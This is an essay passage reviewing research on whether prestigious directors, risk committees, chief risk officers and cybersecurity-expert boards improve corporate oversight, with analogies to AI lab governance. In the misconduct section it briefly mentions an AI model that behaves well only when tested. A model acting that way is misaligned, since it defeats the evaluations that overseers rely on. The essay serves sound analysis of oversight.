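Gogolin, Cummins and Dowling (2018), in *The value of director reputation*, isolated the effect of fame more neatly. They collected 432 appointments, made between 1977 and 2015, of 238 people who at some point won a "best chief executive" award from a magazine or similar source. Some appointments came before the person's first award and others after. Because everyone in the sample eventually won, differences between winners and people who never win could not explain the results.

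A sitting chief executive who had already won an award brought a reported "reputation premium" of about 2 per cent. That figure is the extra return for having both characteristics, in a regression where each one separately had a negative effect, so the net effect was smaller. The raw averages were 0.85 per cent for sitting chief executives with an award and 0.17 per cent for everyone else. Among sitting chief executives, an award added around 1 per cent, which is probably the more useful figure.

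Another version of the paper, *The value of reputation in outside director appointments*, also followed the companies' shares and reports no abnormal returns over one, two or three years. This conflicts with the result for celebrities, though the samples differ, and leaves the long-run benefit of a famous director in doubt.

### Knights, dames and return on assets

British honours give researchers an unusually clear marker of prestige. The monarch awards them twice a year, from the MBE to knighthoods, after committees have considered the candidates, and holders may put the title beside their names. Companies notice these honours. The retailer Currys, for example, mentioned Eileen Burbidge's MBE when it announced her appointment as a director.

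Khedar, Agarwal and Poshakwale (2024), in *Are Prestigious Directors Mere Attractive Ornaments on the Corporate Christmas Tree?*, searched the honours lists for independent directors of companies in the FTSE All-Share index. They compared 375 appointments, made between 2003 and 2020, of people who already held an honour with 2,948 appointments of people who did not. The table shows the average abnormal return over three days.

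| Appointment of an honoured director | Number | Abnormal return | Statistically distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 375 | 0.50% | Yes |
| First on that board | 147 | 1.01% | Yes |
| First, honoured for specialised work | 64 | 1.46% | Yes |
| First, politically connected | 46 | 1.50% | Yes |
| First, honoured for business | 27 | −0.68% | No |
| First, honoured for voluntary work | 10 | 0.38% | No |
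| Board already had one | 228 | 0.24% | No |

Companies that appoint honoured directors tend to be larger than others, and the directors tend to be older and better educated. So Khedar and colleagues matched each appointment with the most similar appointment of a director without an honour, using 15 characteristics of the company, its board and the director. The honoured directors still did better, by 0.69 points overall and by 1.19 points when they were the first honoured director on the board.

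A narrower test compared politically connected directors who held an honour with those who did not, and did the same for specialists. For first appointments, the honour was worth about 1.7 points in both groups. Investors therefore seem to have valued the honour beyond the person's background, although the specialist comparison is rough because the specialists without honours were directors associated with universities.

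Khedar and colleagues concluded that investors see no extra value in a second honoured director. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because a rough calculation puts the 0.77-point gap between first and later appointments just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the conclusion makes sense, because once one distinguished person has looked the company over and agreed to join, investors learn less from the next one doing the same. If labs work the same way, adding another eminent director to a board that already has several should reassure investors very little.

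The share price rose most at companies that were small, volatile or unprofitable. Appointing a first honoured director raised the price by 1.79 per cent at companies below the median size and by 0.22 per cent at those above it. The increase was also larger where one person was both chief executive and chair, though there were only 18 such companies. Khedar and colleagues interpreted these patterns as evidence that investors expected honoured directors to monitor management. The patterns fit the signalling account about as well, because an endorsement matters most when investors know little about a company.

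The researchers tested whether companies really improved by comparing their return on assets (profit relative to the assets a company uses) two and three years before an appointment with the average over the three years after it. Companies that appointed honoured directors gained 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points more than comparable companies that appointed other directors. The lower figure comes from reweighting all the comparison companies so that as a group they resembled the companies with honoured directors. The higher figure comes from pairing companies. Again, only first appointments made a clear difference.

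The average company in the sample had a return on assets of about 6 per cent and a board of nine, so these gains would mean that replacing one director raised profitability by roughly a third. Other changes at these companies presumably contributed, and matching can remove only the differences that researchers can observe.

Khedar and colleagues tried two further corrections. One used the share of companies in the same industry that appointed honoured directors, on the assumption that an industry's habits affect whether a company makes such an appointment but do not otherwise affect its profits. This method produced an estimated gain of 14.3 points, which is more than twice the average company's return on assets and too large for a part-time director to have caused. A likelier explanation is that industries appoint more honoured people when business is going well, which would violate that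 assumption.

The other correction estimated how likely each company was to appoint an honoured director, then allowed for that likelihood when comparing profits. It gave a gain of 1.5 points, with weaker statistical support. Khedar and colleagues took this as a sign that self-selection was not driving their results, but a test in the industry method indicated that the appointments were correlated with other influences on profits. I find the short-run price effect believable and the effect on profits much less so.

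### How prestigious directors and firms find each other

A company selling shares to the public for the first time has the most to gain from eminent directors, because investors know so little about it. In 2003 the management scholar Trevis Certo applied Spence's condition to these share sales, arguing that bad firms struggle to recruit prestigious directors because such people are reluctant to join a weak company. That reluctance gives investors only limited protection, though. Prestigious people joined the board of the blood-testing company Theranos, which defrauded its investors.

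In *Shoot for the Stars?*, Acharya and Pollock (2013) studied which newly public companies recruit prestigious directors. They followed 210 American companies for five years after they went public between 2001 and 2004. An average board had about eight members, three of them prestigious. The more prestigious directors a company already had, the more likely its next recruit was to be prestigious, so a board's prestige is partly a result of its earlier prestige. The effect weakened as the number of prestigious directors grew, and seems to have reversed on boards with more than about eight of them.

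Acharya and Pollock expected chief executives to value the prestige that a distinguished director brings but to fear the challenge to their own authority. They found that prestigious chief executives were more likely to recruit prestigious directors when the board had few outsiders, and less likely to when it had many. Founders who still ran their companies also tended to recruit more prestigious directors than hired chief executives did. Acharya and Pollock explain this by arguing that a secure chief executive has less to fear. If so, eminent directors tend to join boards where they are least able to overrule management. This may apply to the frontier labs, several of which are run by a founder.

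A director may also owe her seat to the person she is supposed to watch. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured the share of directors who had joined since the chief executive took office. Where that share was higher, companies invested more, and chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after poor results. Their pay was also higher, but no more closely tied to performance. Long-serving chief executives have more such directors, and may have kept their jobs because they were good at them, so the pattern does not prove that loyalty is the cause.

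The measure also needs adjusting for the labs. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since its founding, so every outside director counts as co-opted, including those the trust elected. For a lab, it is more useful to know who chose a director and who could remove her than whether she joined after the chief executive.

*Hiring Cheerleaders* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2012) examined stock analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy, who had publicly rated a company before joining its board. Of these future directors' recommendations, 82.0 per cent were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 56.9 per cent of other analysts'. They had also been worse analysts than their peers. After they joined, the companies manipulated their reported earnings more and performed poorly.

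Such analysts are rarely famous, but they have expertise and meet the formal definition of independence. An analyst may join a company because she sincerely admires it, but a company that wants to avoid trouble can easily find such people by reading their published opinions. Anyone judging a lab's new safety expert can usually do the same check by reading her papers, interviews and posts. If she criticised the lab in public before it recruited her, that is modest evidence that the lab wanted more than approval.

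### When the chief executive is the celebrity

In *Superstar CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2008) made the best-known case against business celebrity. They gathered awards that magazines and other organisations gave to American chief executives between 1975 and 2002. Winners usually perform worse afterwards, partly because people tend to win after an unusually good year and the next year is likely to be more ordinary. To allow for this, Malmendier and Tate compared each winner with the non-winner who had looked most likely to win at the time.

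Over the next three years, the winners' companies did 15 to 26 per cent worse for shareholders. The winners' pay still rose. They wrote more books, joined more outside boards and had better golf handicaps than non-winners. Their companies also became more likely to report earnings that exactly met analysts' forecasts, a common sign that someone has adjusted the figures. The damage occurred mainly at companies where shareholders had little power over management.

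Malmendier and Tate acknowledged that a trait such as charisma might lead to both awards and trouble. Malmendier also joked that the magazines might be "good at picking people who are going to underperform", according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Superstar CEO Curse*.

In *The Burden of Celebrity*, Wade, Porac and colleagues studied one of the same awards, *Financial World*'s CEO of the Year, and found that share prices tended to rise when the magazine announced it. Investors seem to have welcomed an honour that Malmendier and Tate found came before a decline. This is a good reason for caution in interpreting the small share price rises that follow the appointment of honoured directors.

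Only some of this applies to directors. A chief executive runs the company every day, and fame makes that person harder to challenge. A director has one vote among nine or so and doesn't prepare the accounts, so she couldn't do much of the same damage. Fame may even help her do her job if it gives her the confidence to argue with management. The distraction does apply to directors, because the award winners who collect outside board seats are the same people other companies recruit as prestigious directors, so a lab that appoints one gets someone who has just taken on many other commitments.

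The finding applies more directly to the labs' chief executives than to their directors. *Time* magazine named Sam Altman its CEO of the Year in 2023, and most other heads of frontier labs are famous too. Malmendier and Tate concluded that boards should watch a chief executive more closely after an award.

### Harm to people who own no shares

Nearly all these studies measure what shareholders gain or lose. An accident at an AI lab could hurt a great many people who own no shares in it, and shareholders' losses would not reflect that harm.

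Suppose a lab is worth $500 billion and wants to release a model that would add $10 billion to its value. The release also carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would do $3,000 billion of damage to other people. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so the risk of disaster costs them $5 billion on average and the release still leaves them $5 billion better off. Even if all of the company's value went to the victims, other people would still lose $25 billion on average.

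A director who stopped this release would do the world a great service. But if investors had foreseen it when she joined, she would look like a bad appointment in an event study, because the shares would have fallen by 1 per cent. That is about as much as shares rose when a British board appointed its first knight or dame.

Return on assets has the same defect. Testing reduces a lab's profits this year, but the disasters it prevents don't appear in the accounts. A careless lab with a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year would get through a three-year study unharmed 97 times out of 100, and would then look more efficient than its careful rival. A director who persuaded a lab to cut testing could therefore seem to have improved the lab.

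A director who prevents a serious accident serves both shareholders and the public, because an accident can also bring the company lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. But the larger the disaster, the smaller the share of the harm the company would pay for, and the less the two groups' interests overlap. The studies of prestige are therefore least informative about the largest risks.

Even shareholders' opinions of the labs' own appointments would be difficult to measure. In Gogolin and colleagues' sample, three-day abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 3.8 per cent. With that much variation, a researcher would need nearly 60 appointments to distinguish a true effect of 1 per cent from chance, and more than 200 for an effect of 0.5 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic have only about 20 directors and trustees between them.

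Research on misconduct is more relevant to our question. Khedar and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao, who found that directors with stronger reputations were more likely to dissent in board votes and less likely to incur regulatory sanctions. Dissent is at least something a director does, and a symbolic board lacks it. The finding on sanctions is harder to interpret, because a director with a reputation to protect may avoid companies that are likely to get into trouble.

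The evidence on chief executives is the opposite. Khedar and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Jiatao Li and co-authors, who found that award-winning chief executives were more likely to commit financial misconduct and attributed this to an inflated sense of entitlement. Misreported accounts mainly hurt investors, and a regulator can usually discover them afterwards. A director who is good at preventing financial misconduct may not know what to ask about a model that behaves well only when it is being tested.

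## Did financial experts and risk committees make banks safer?

Research on banks comes closer to our question than research on share prices does, because economists have measured how much risk banks take as well as how much money they make. A change in the law also created something close to an experiment. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required publicly traded American banks with at least $10 billion of assets to have a board risk committee. Some already had one, and the others had to create one by July 2015.

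Studying banks that had to set up a risk committee helps with the problem of selection, because a fall in risk at those banks is more likely to be due to the committee than a fall at banks that chose to have one.

The law also asked for more than a name on an organisation chart. According to Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, the committee had to be separate from the board's other committees, have an independent chair, meet at least once a quarter and include an expert in risk management. Banks with at least $50 billion of assets also had to appoint a chief risk officer, an executive who oversees risk across the whole bank. (In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for committees to $50 billion as well.)

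Besides volatility, which is how much a bank's share price moves from day to day, the studies rely on three measures:

- Tail risk is the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, or about a dozen days.
- Impaired assets are mostly loans that borrowers have stopped repaying on time.
- The Sharpe ratio is the return on the shares above a safe interest rate, divided by their volatility. Shares that return 10 per cent when the safe rate is 2 per cent, with a volatility of 20 per cent, have a ratio of 0.4.

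### Committees that the law imposed

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues tested the mandate in two ways in *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2024). They first measured how risk changed at banks that were subject to the law but did not comply when it passed. For a bank that set up its committee in 2012, for example, they compared the years up to 2010 with the years from 2013. They then subtracted the change at banks that were also subject to the law but already had a committee. Both groups faced the rest of Dodd-Frank, including new stress tests and limits on trading, so the subtraction should remove most of the effect of those rules.

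Their other test used the $10 billion threshold, because banks just above and just below it are much alike except that the law applies only to the larger ones. The researchers compared banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets that had no risk committee when the law passed, some of which then had to create one.

*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports 120 versions of these analyses, using five measures of risk and data from 2005 to 2018. The required committee or risk officer was associated with significantly lower risk in 3 per cent of the versions and significantly higher risk in 14 per cent. The other 83 per cent showed no clear effect. If the mandate did nothing, about 3 per cent of the versions would still show significantly lower risk by chance. The 14 per cent is harder to attribute to chance, but the versions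 reuse the same banks, so it is weak evidence that the mandate made banks riskier.

The 2019 version of the study also found strong evidence that banks in general became less risky after the law passed. A bank that looked only at its own record would therefore have seen its risk fall and might have credited its new committee. Banks also used the word "risk" more often, from 170 times in the average annual report for 2005 to 322 times in the one for 2015. But the extra attention had nothing to do with the mandate for committees and risk officers, according to a summary by Drexel LeBow, the business school of one of the researchers.

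These results do not rule out a small benefit. The 2019 version covered only 94 banks, and other rule changes may have hidden any effect the committees had. The mandate also provides evidence only about banks that had not chosen to have a committee.

### Committees that banks chose

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, also studied banks that created a risk committee voluntarily. They followed publicly traded American banks from 2003 to 2018, when the share with a risk committee rose from 5 per cent to 71 per cent. For banks with more than $10 billion of assets, they counted a committee as voluntary if the bank created it before 2010 and as forced if it did so in 2010 or later. They compared each bank with itself before and after it had a committee, and adjusted for whatever affected all the banks in a given year.

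They looked at eight measures of risk, loan quality and performance. The table shows those that changed clearly.

| | Voluntary committee (before 2010) | Forced committee (2010 or later) |
|---|---|---|
| Having a committee | Lower tail risk, but higher share volatility, lower return on equity and lower share returns | None |
| Having more risk expertise on it | Fewer impaired loans, higher Sharpe ratio | Higher loan losses, higher return on assets and on equity |

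The mandatory committees did not reduce risk, which agrees with the other team's result. The voluntary committees are harder to interpret. Banks with them suffered less on the very worst days, but their share prices were more volatile overall. The paper's abstract describes this as "lower risk", although the results are mixed.

The benefit of expertise on voluntary committees looks large. When a committee went from having no experts to having experts in half its seats, impaired loans fell by 0.25 per cent of the bank's assets. Impaired loans averaged 0.5 per cent of assets at banks with committees in 2006, so this would halve them. But the researchers defined expertise loosely enough to include a marketing executive with an MBA. Directors qualified if they had served on another company's risk committee, had been a finance chief or treasurer elsewhere, or held an MBA or a master's degree in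 finance.

The paper's conclusions also changed before publication. In a working paper dated December 2021, Stulz and colleagues found no evidence that banks with committees took less risk, and concluded that setting one up does not reduce risk on average. They also found no sign that entrenched managers had kept committees out. In the published version, they report the benefits at banks that set up committees voluntarily, and limited evidence that entrenchment played a role. Banks where more of the directors had joined under the current chief executive were less likely to have a committee, but only in the analysis with the most control variables.

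It was sensible to separate willing banks from unwilling ones, because an average over both could have hidden a real benefit. But dividing a small sample also makes chance findings more likely. Eight measures, two groups of banks and two ways of describing a committee make 32 results, and two or three of them would probably look significant even if committees did nothing. Nine were significant, which is too many to attribute to chance alone, but some of the nine are unfavourable to committees.

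### Willing banks or careful banks?

If the voluntary adopters' advantage is real, the reason may be that committees work when a bank wants them. A chief executive who asked for a committee will probably give it good directors and honest reports, while one who had to accept it can treat it as a formality, much as companies in the studies of decoupling adopted pay plans and then ignored them.

Or careful banks may be more likely to set up risk committees. A new chief executive who thinks the bank has been reckless might sell its riskiest assets and set up a risk committee in the same year. The bank's tail risk would then fall after it set up the committee, even if the committee did nothing. Comparing each bank with itself over time accounts for lasting differences in caution between banks, but not for a bank becoming more cautious.

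The evidence on early adopters doesn't fit either account neatly. In 2006 the banks with risk committees were larger and more complex than the others and had less capital to absorb losses. They seem to have had more risks to manage, rather than being unusually cautious. Stulz and his co-authors argue that we should expect this, because a bank that mainly lends to households and small firms can judge its risks from its accounts, which its audit committee already checks. But a bank that trades derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) needs forecasts of what it could lose, and someone on the board has to check whether those forecasts are good.

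If so, the law imposed committees largely on banks that had little use for them, and the committees' failure to reduce risk does not show that the directors treated the work as a formality. A good committee might even lead a bank to take more risk, because a board may be more willing to take risks when it trusts its measurements of them.

In 2006, 24 of the 61 large banks in the sample had a risk committee, though no law required one. These banks came through the crisis of 2007 and 2008 no better than the rest. Their shares were as volatile, their tail risk was as high, they had as many bad loans, and their return on assets was lower. They should have done better if committees work when banks want them, or if careful banks are the ones that choose to have them. The test had only 77 observations, so it could have missed a modest benefit. But risk committees exist to prepare for banking crises,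 so this result makes the later advantage of the voluntary adopters less convincing.

Also, some of the larger banks counted as forced to set up a risk committee would presumably have done so anyway. By 2018, 54 per cent of banks with less than $10 billion of assets had one, even though the mandate did not cover them.

No law like Dodd-Frank required OpenAI to create its Safety and Security Committee, so the closer comparison is with banks that set up risk committees voluntarily. The evidence from those banks is only a weak reason to expect less risk at OpenAI because it has the committee.

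### What the committees do

To find out whether risk committees do substantive work, one member of Stulz's team interviewed 19 committee chairs in 2017, 14 of them at banks. The interviews averaged more than two hours. Every chair who said whom they mainly dealt with named the chief risk officer, and most spoke to that officer by phone as well as in person. None described a chief executive obstructing them. The researchers concluded that the committees actively monitor their banks.

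This is useful evidence that some risk committees are more than symbolic, but it comes from the chairs themselves. The team had identified 203 financial firms with such committees, and the chairs who agreed to a two-hour interview probably take the job more seriously than most.

Some of the answers could support either view. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5, the chairs gave an average of 1.7 for how often the committee disagreed with management about risk policy. This could be because executives drop plans they expect the committee to reject, or because the committee rarely objects to anything.

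The chairs also estimated that regulatory matters took up 54 per cent of their meeting time. It is unclear whether this left enough time for new problems. The researchers had two language models read the bank transcripts. GPT-5 Mini classified 38 per cent of the clear answers as saying there was enough time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 75 per cent that way. If a law makes a committee spend half its meetings on compliance, that might help to explain why mandatory committees achieved so little, though voluntary committees had to follow the same rules after 2010.

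Even a diligent committee depends on what executives tell it. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost $6 billion on trades by its London investment office, although it had a risk committee and a chief risk officer. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, told senators that the London office had misinformed senior managers, who therefore misinformed the committee. He thought it "a little unrealistic to expect the risk committee to capture something like this".

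The committee's membership did not help. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) noted that its members were the president of the American Museum of Natural History, the head of a manufacturing and technology company, and an investor who had last worked on Wall Street in 1985. The natural remedy would be to appoint people who understand modern finance.

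### When experts favour more risk

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk in the years before the financial crisis, as measured by both their balance sheets and the behaviour of their shares. These banks performed slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse during it. In a 2010 draft by Minton and colleagues, the link between expertise and poor performance during the crisis was stronger at larger banks.

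The researchers' explanation is that the experts supported the extra risk. This makes sense if directors work for shareholders, because bank shareholders can gain from bets that are bad for everyone else. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $90 million. It can hold safe loans that will be worth $104 million, which leaves $14 million for shareholders. Or it can hold a risky portfolio with an even chance of being worth $125 million or $75 million. Shareholders then get $35 million or nothing, an average of $17.5 million, so they prefer the risky portfolio even though it is worth $4 million less on average. When the bet fails, the government's deposit insurance pays the missing $15 million, so insured depositors have little reason to object.

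Expertise makes a director better at pursuing a goal, but that goal may not be safety. A director who understands the risky portfolio well enough to approve it is more useful to these shareholders than one who is nervous about it.

Selection could also explain the finding. A bank that plans to trade complicated mortgage securities will want directors who understand them, and would probably trade them even without those directors. Or the experts may have shared their industry's mistake. Many had built their careers when house prices rarely fell nationwide, and that experience may have made them more confident than an outsider would have been.

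A study of German banks gives some support to the overconfidence explanation. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) examined 200 regional cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009. Banks whose supervisory boards had more financial expertise took more risk and performed no better. Cooperative banks belong to their members, who cannot sell their stakes on a stock market when the price rises, so the argument about shareholders fits them less well. The researchers suspected that entrepreneurs on the boards were overconfident.

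In *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* (2026), the legal scholar David Wishnick argues that the problem persisted after Dodd-Frank. The law requires an expert on each committee, but people usually gain that expertise in risk departments that aim for the amount of risk that suits shareholders. The Federal Reserve could have told the committees to put the bank's safety first, but mostly did not. Wishnick read the committee charters of the 16 largest banks the Federal Reserve supervises and found that 10 never mention the bank's safety and soundness or the stability of the financial system.

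His main example is Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. It had put its customers' deposits into long-term government bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Its risk committee included a former undersecretary of the Treasury and former senior partners of Accenture and Ernst & Young, and in the bank's last year it met far more often than most. In April 2022 the bank broke one of its own limits on interest-rate risk. The committee let the bank's risk staff change how they calculated the limit, which removed the breach without reducing the risk. The same year, the committee approved the sale of contracts that protected the bank against rising rates. The sale raised short-term profits. Three months before the bank failed, the committee allowed it to pass $294 million to its parent company to support payments to shareholders. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund about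 $16 billion.

Wishnick interprets these decisions as a gamble on the shareholders' behalf. When a bank is close to failure, its owners have little left to lose from another bet but would keep the winnings. The directors may also just have misjudged where interest rates were going. Their expertise is debatable too, because their backgrounds in consulting, auditing and public office, though impressive, are not the same as experience managing a bank's interest-rate risk.

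An expert director could raise risk at a frontier lab too, by reassuring colleagues about a release that they would otherwise have questioned.

### The rank and pay of the chief risk officer

More encouraging evidence comes from a study that looked mainly below the board. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured how much power the people who manage risk have inside a bank. They collected data for 1994 to 2009 on 72 banks, which held 78 per cent of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007, and combined six facts about each bank into an index:

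- whether it had a chief risk officer, or someone doing the same job
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

The researchers used a statistical method to set the weights so that the index captured as much as possible of what the six measures have in common.

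Banks that scored well on the index before the crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index had about 11 per cent less tail risk. Banks with stronger risk management also held fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this link disappeared in tests that controlled more carefully for bank size, so there is some doubt about what the risk managers prevented.

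Selection is a problem here too. After the Russian financial crisis of 1998, the banks that had suffered the worst losses did not strengthen their risk management any more than other banks did, and it remained weaker for the next decade. This suggests that some banks have a lasting culture that produces both large risks and weak controls. But Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the influence of any trait that stays the same. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was about 13 per cent lower. The bank might have become more cautious in general, which would both raise the index and cut risk. Further tests suggested that this did not fully explain the result, though the researchers acknowledged that the effect of risk management is very hard to separate from that of general caution.

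The index may succeed where the mandate failed because it measures how much power a risk officer has, not just whether the bank has one. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer or an equivalent, and many of those banks did terribly in the crisis. Even in 2009, the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 44 per cent of the banks. Balasubramanyan and her co-authors found no benefit from the required posts and concluded that other aspects of risk management may matter more than having a committee or a risk officer.

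Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with more finance veterans among their independent directors tended to have weaker internal risk management. They describe the two as substitutes, meaning that a bank builds strong controls when its directors lack expertise. This could help explain why expert boards did so badly in the crisis. A board that trusts its own judgement may see less need for a powerful risk officer, but part-time directors cannot watch the trading desks every day.

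This research suggests looking at a lab's head of safety as well as its directors, and checking whether that person is a senior executive, can reach the board without going through the chief executive, and earns about as much as the people who build and sell the models. Ellul and Yerramilli could study pay because listed American companies must publish what their best-paid executives earn. Salaries would be a poorer guide at a lab whose executives own large amounts of its stock.

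## Do directors who understand cybersecurity prevent breaches?

For a board, overseeing cybersecurity is more like overseeing AI safety than overseeing a bank's loans is, because the subject is technical and changes quickly, and few directors know much about it. *Inexpert Supervision* (Lowry, Vance and Vance, 2025) examined 1,000 randomly chosen American listed companies. All of them disclosed a financial expert on the board, but fewer than 15 per cent disclosed anyone with cybersecurity expertise. Even among 239 directors on cybersecurity committees at 62 firms, only one had a formal education in the subject, according to a count cited by Harvard Business Review (2026).

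People who work with boards mostly say that directors who understand cybersecurity oversee it better. Statistics on breaches are much less clear, partly because companies can report only the breaches they notice and often look for such directors after an attack.

### What directors ask, and whom they rely on

Lowry and her co-authors interviewed 20 directors, five of whom had cybersecurity expertise, and 18 security executives and consultants who work with boards. Most of the executives were chief information security officers (CISOs), who run a company's defences against hackers.

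The directors took cybersecurity seriously, and half of them worried that one of their companies would suffer the next famous breach. Their boards received reports from the CISO at least once a year and asked questions about them. Boards with and without experts did much the same things, but most of the security specialists thought the discussions differed.

Directors without expertise tended to ask "How are we doing?" or, after a breach in the news, whether the same thing could happen to them. Some relied on lists of questions from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD). One consultant said that anyone can find a first question in a beginner's guide, but that the hard part is asking follow-up questions, which depend on what the CISO has just said. An expert director used the phrase "a dialogue of the deaf" to describe briefings at which the CISO speaks in engineering terms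 and the directors nod and thank him without having understood.

Many boards did not know what they ought to be told, so the CISO decided for them. CISOs taught directors the basics, told them how secure the company should aim to be and helped choose what went into the reports. One gave the board a list of questions to ask at its meetings. Lowry and colleagues call this "circular governance", because the person being supervised sets the terms. These boards deferred to CISOs because they knew too little to do anything else. Earlier research had often blamed such deference on powerful chief executives, but CISOs usually rank at least two levels below the chief executive.

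Relying on a CISO who wants to look good is risky. One told the researchers that a former boss always said to "paint your performance in the best possible light" for the board. The researchers also surveyed 33 other CISOs, whose median estimate was that 40 per cent of CISOs filter their reports to make themselves or their superiors look better. Only 2 per cent of those invited to take the survey replied, so the figure is rough. Four of the five expert directors considered filtering a concern. Many of the other directors doubted that it happened, and one compared CISOs to internal auditors, who aren't trying to hide anything.

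The study's most persuasive evidence comes from two directors who took on extra work. The first, a cybersecurity expert, asked the board to commission an independent review of the company's security. When the other directors asked what the worry was, the expert replied, "I don't know what to be worried about if I don't know." The company's CISO said the review would not have happened without this director, and that the company might never have started measuring how mature its defences were. The second director had no cybersecurity expertise and met the security executives every two months to go through the issues in depth. One of those executives described the meetings as three to four hours of training for the director.

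The review is a good example of a director's effect, and the testimony about it is fairly credible because it comes from the person who had to do the extra work. It does not show whether the company later had fewer breaches.

### Symbolic oversight by people who believe in it

Most of the directors in these interviews thought that they were doing the job properly, which suggests that symbolic oversight isn't always a deliberate show for outsiders. The table shows the answers to two of the questions from the people who addressed them.

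| | Directors without expertise | Expert directors | Security executives and consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does expertise substantially affect the questions directors ask? | 3 yes, 8 no, 2 mixed | 5 yes | 12 yes, 1 mixed |
| Does effective oversight need expertise? | 5 yes, 8 no, 2 mixed | 4 yes, 1 mixed or unclear | 12 yes, 1 no, 3 mixed or unclear |

One director invited the company's CISO to join the interview. When asked whether an expert on the board would improve oversight, the director said, "I don't see how it would." The CISO disagreed and said an expert would make oversight more structured and thorough.

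If directors already believe that their oversight works, neither the threat of lawsuits nor concern for their reputations is likely to improve it much. A director may watch a company as closely as she can and still miss a problem.

The University of Queensland's *Australian boards urged to boost cybersecurity skills* (2022) reports that directors interviewed from 43 organisations were not always sure what their duties were. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Beyond the firewall* (2026) found that boards often concentrate on compliance or financial risk while CISOs struggle with technical complexity, and that the two groups have trouble understanding each other.

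The directors who saw no need for an expert had some good arguments. A board has limited seats, and a specialist may have little to contribute on other subjects. Colleagues may rely too heavily on the specialist, whose knowledge may also be out of date within five years. "We're in the judgment business, we're not in the expertise business," one said. Most of these directors thought they could hire consultants for technical help. The experts replied that a board unable to judge its CISO's work would also struggle to judge a consultant's.

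The interviews cannot settle this disagreement. Only five of the interviewees were expert directors, and the researchers found people to interview partly through earlier interviewees, who may know others with similar opinions. Expert directors also have an interest in believing that their expertise is valuable, as other directors do in believing that they can manage without it. Lowry and colleagues acknowledge that such biases are possible and perhaps likely.

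The executives' and consultants' opinions help somewhat, although they have interests too. A director who understands security may support a larger budget for it. But she can also embarrass a CISO in front of the board, so it counts for something that so many of them wanted one. (One CISO did complain that expert directors can get too involved and take up the security team's time.)

The larger gap is that the study did not measure breaches. The quality of a board's questions may not predict them, because breaches also depend on how good the CISO is and how determined the attacker is. The researchers note in their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog that they did not weigh all the costs and benefits of appointing an expert.

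### How good directors can look harmful

Breaches are also difficult to measure. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) exam
ines breaches that companies reported between 2005 and 2014. Companies with a board technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year than companies without one. The difference came mainly from recently created committees and from attacks by outsiders. As a committee became more established, its company became less likely to have a breach.

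Better detection could explain this. Suppose a company suffers ten intrusions over several years and notices three. It then appoints an expert, who persuades it to improve its defences and its monitoring. Over the next few years it suffers six intrusions and notices five. Its reported breaches have risen from three to five, even though intrusions have fallen by 40 per cent. A new committee might also uncover intrusions that began before it existed, which would fit the finding about young committees.

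Firms may also appoint cybersecurity experts to their boards because they have had a breach. Suppose that 1,000 firms each have a 2 per cent chance of a breach in any year, and that experts make no difference. In the first year, 20 firms suffer a breach. Ten of these appoint an expert before the year ends, and so do ten of the other 980. Half of the firms with an expert have then had a breach that year, compared with about 1 per cent of the firms without one, so experts appear to raise the risk.

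The following year, every firm again has a 2 per cent chance of a breach. A researcher who compared each firm with its own past would see the risk at firms with experts fall from 50 per cent to 2 per cent, and might conclude, just as wrongly, that experts prevent nearly all breaches.

*Board technology expertise and data breaches*, Frank's doctoral dissertation at Drexel University, covers 70,606 firm-years (a firm-year is one company observed for one year) from 2004 to 2021, with 1,080 confirmed breaches. In a simple comparison, most of the committees and kinds of expertise she examined were associated with more breaches. She suggests that firms often strengthen their oversight in response to an attack. After she controlled for each firm's lasting characteristics, cybersecurity committees were associated with significantly fewer breaches. The committees may have helped, but the same two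 results could appear even if they did nothing, if firms tended to create them after a breach.

Companies do respond to attacks in this way. Firms with past breaches are more likely to write oversight of information technology (IT) into their audit committees' charters, according to an American Accounting Association summary of research on those committees. OpenAI has also made some safety appointments after incidents. Counting the incidents that AI labs disclose would have both problems, and a lab whose directors insisted on thorough monitoring could easily report more incidents than a careless competitor.

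Higgs and colleagues also found that share prices fell less after an outside attack if the company had a technology committee. They consider the committee a signal that the company can detect and respond to breaches. But investors may have trusted that signal too readily. *What is the role of the board‐level technology committee?* reviews 50 committee charters and finds that most committees focused on developing new products. Fewer than half of the charters included managing operational risk, which covers data breaches.

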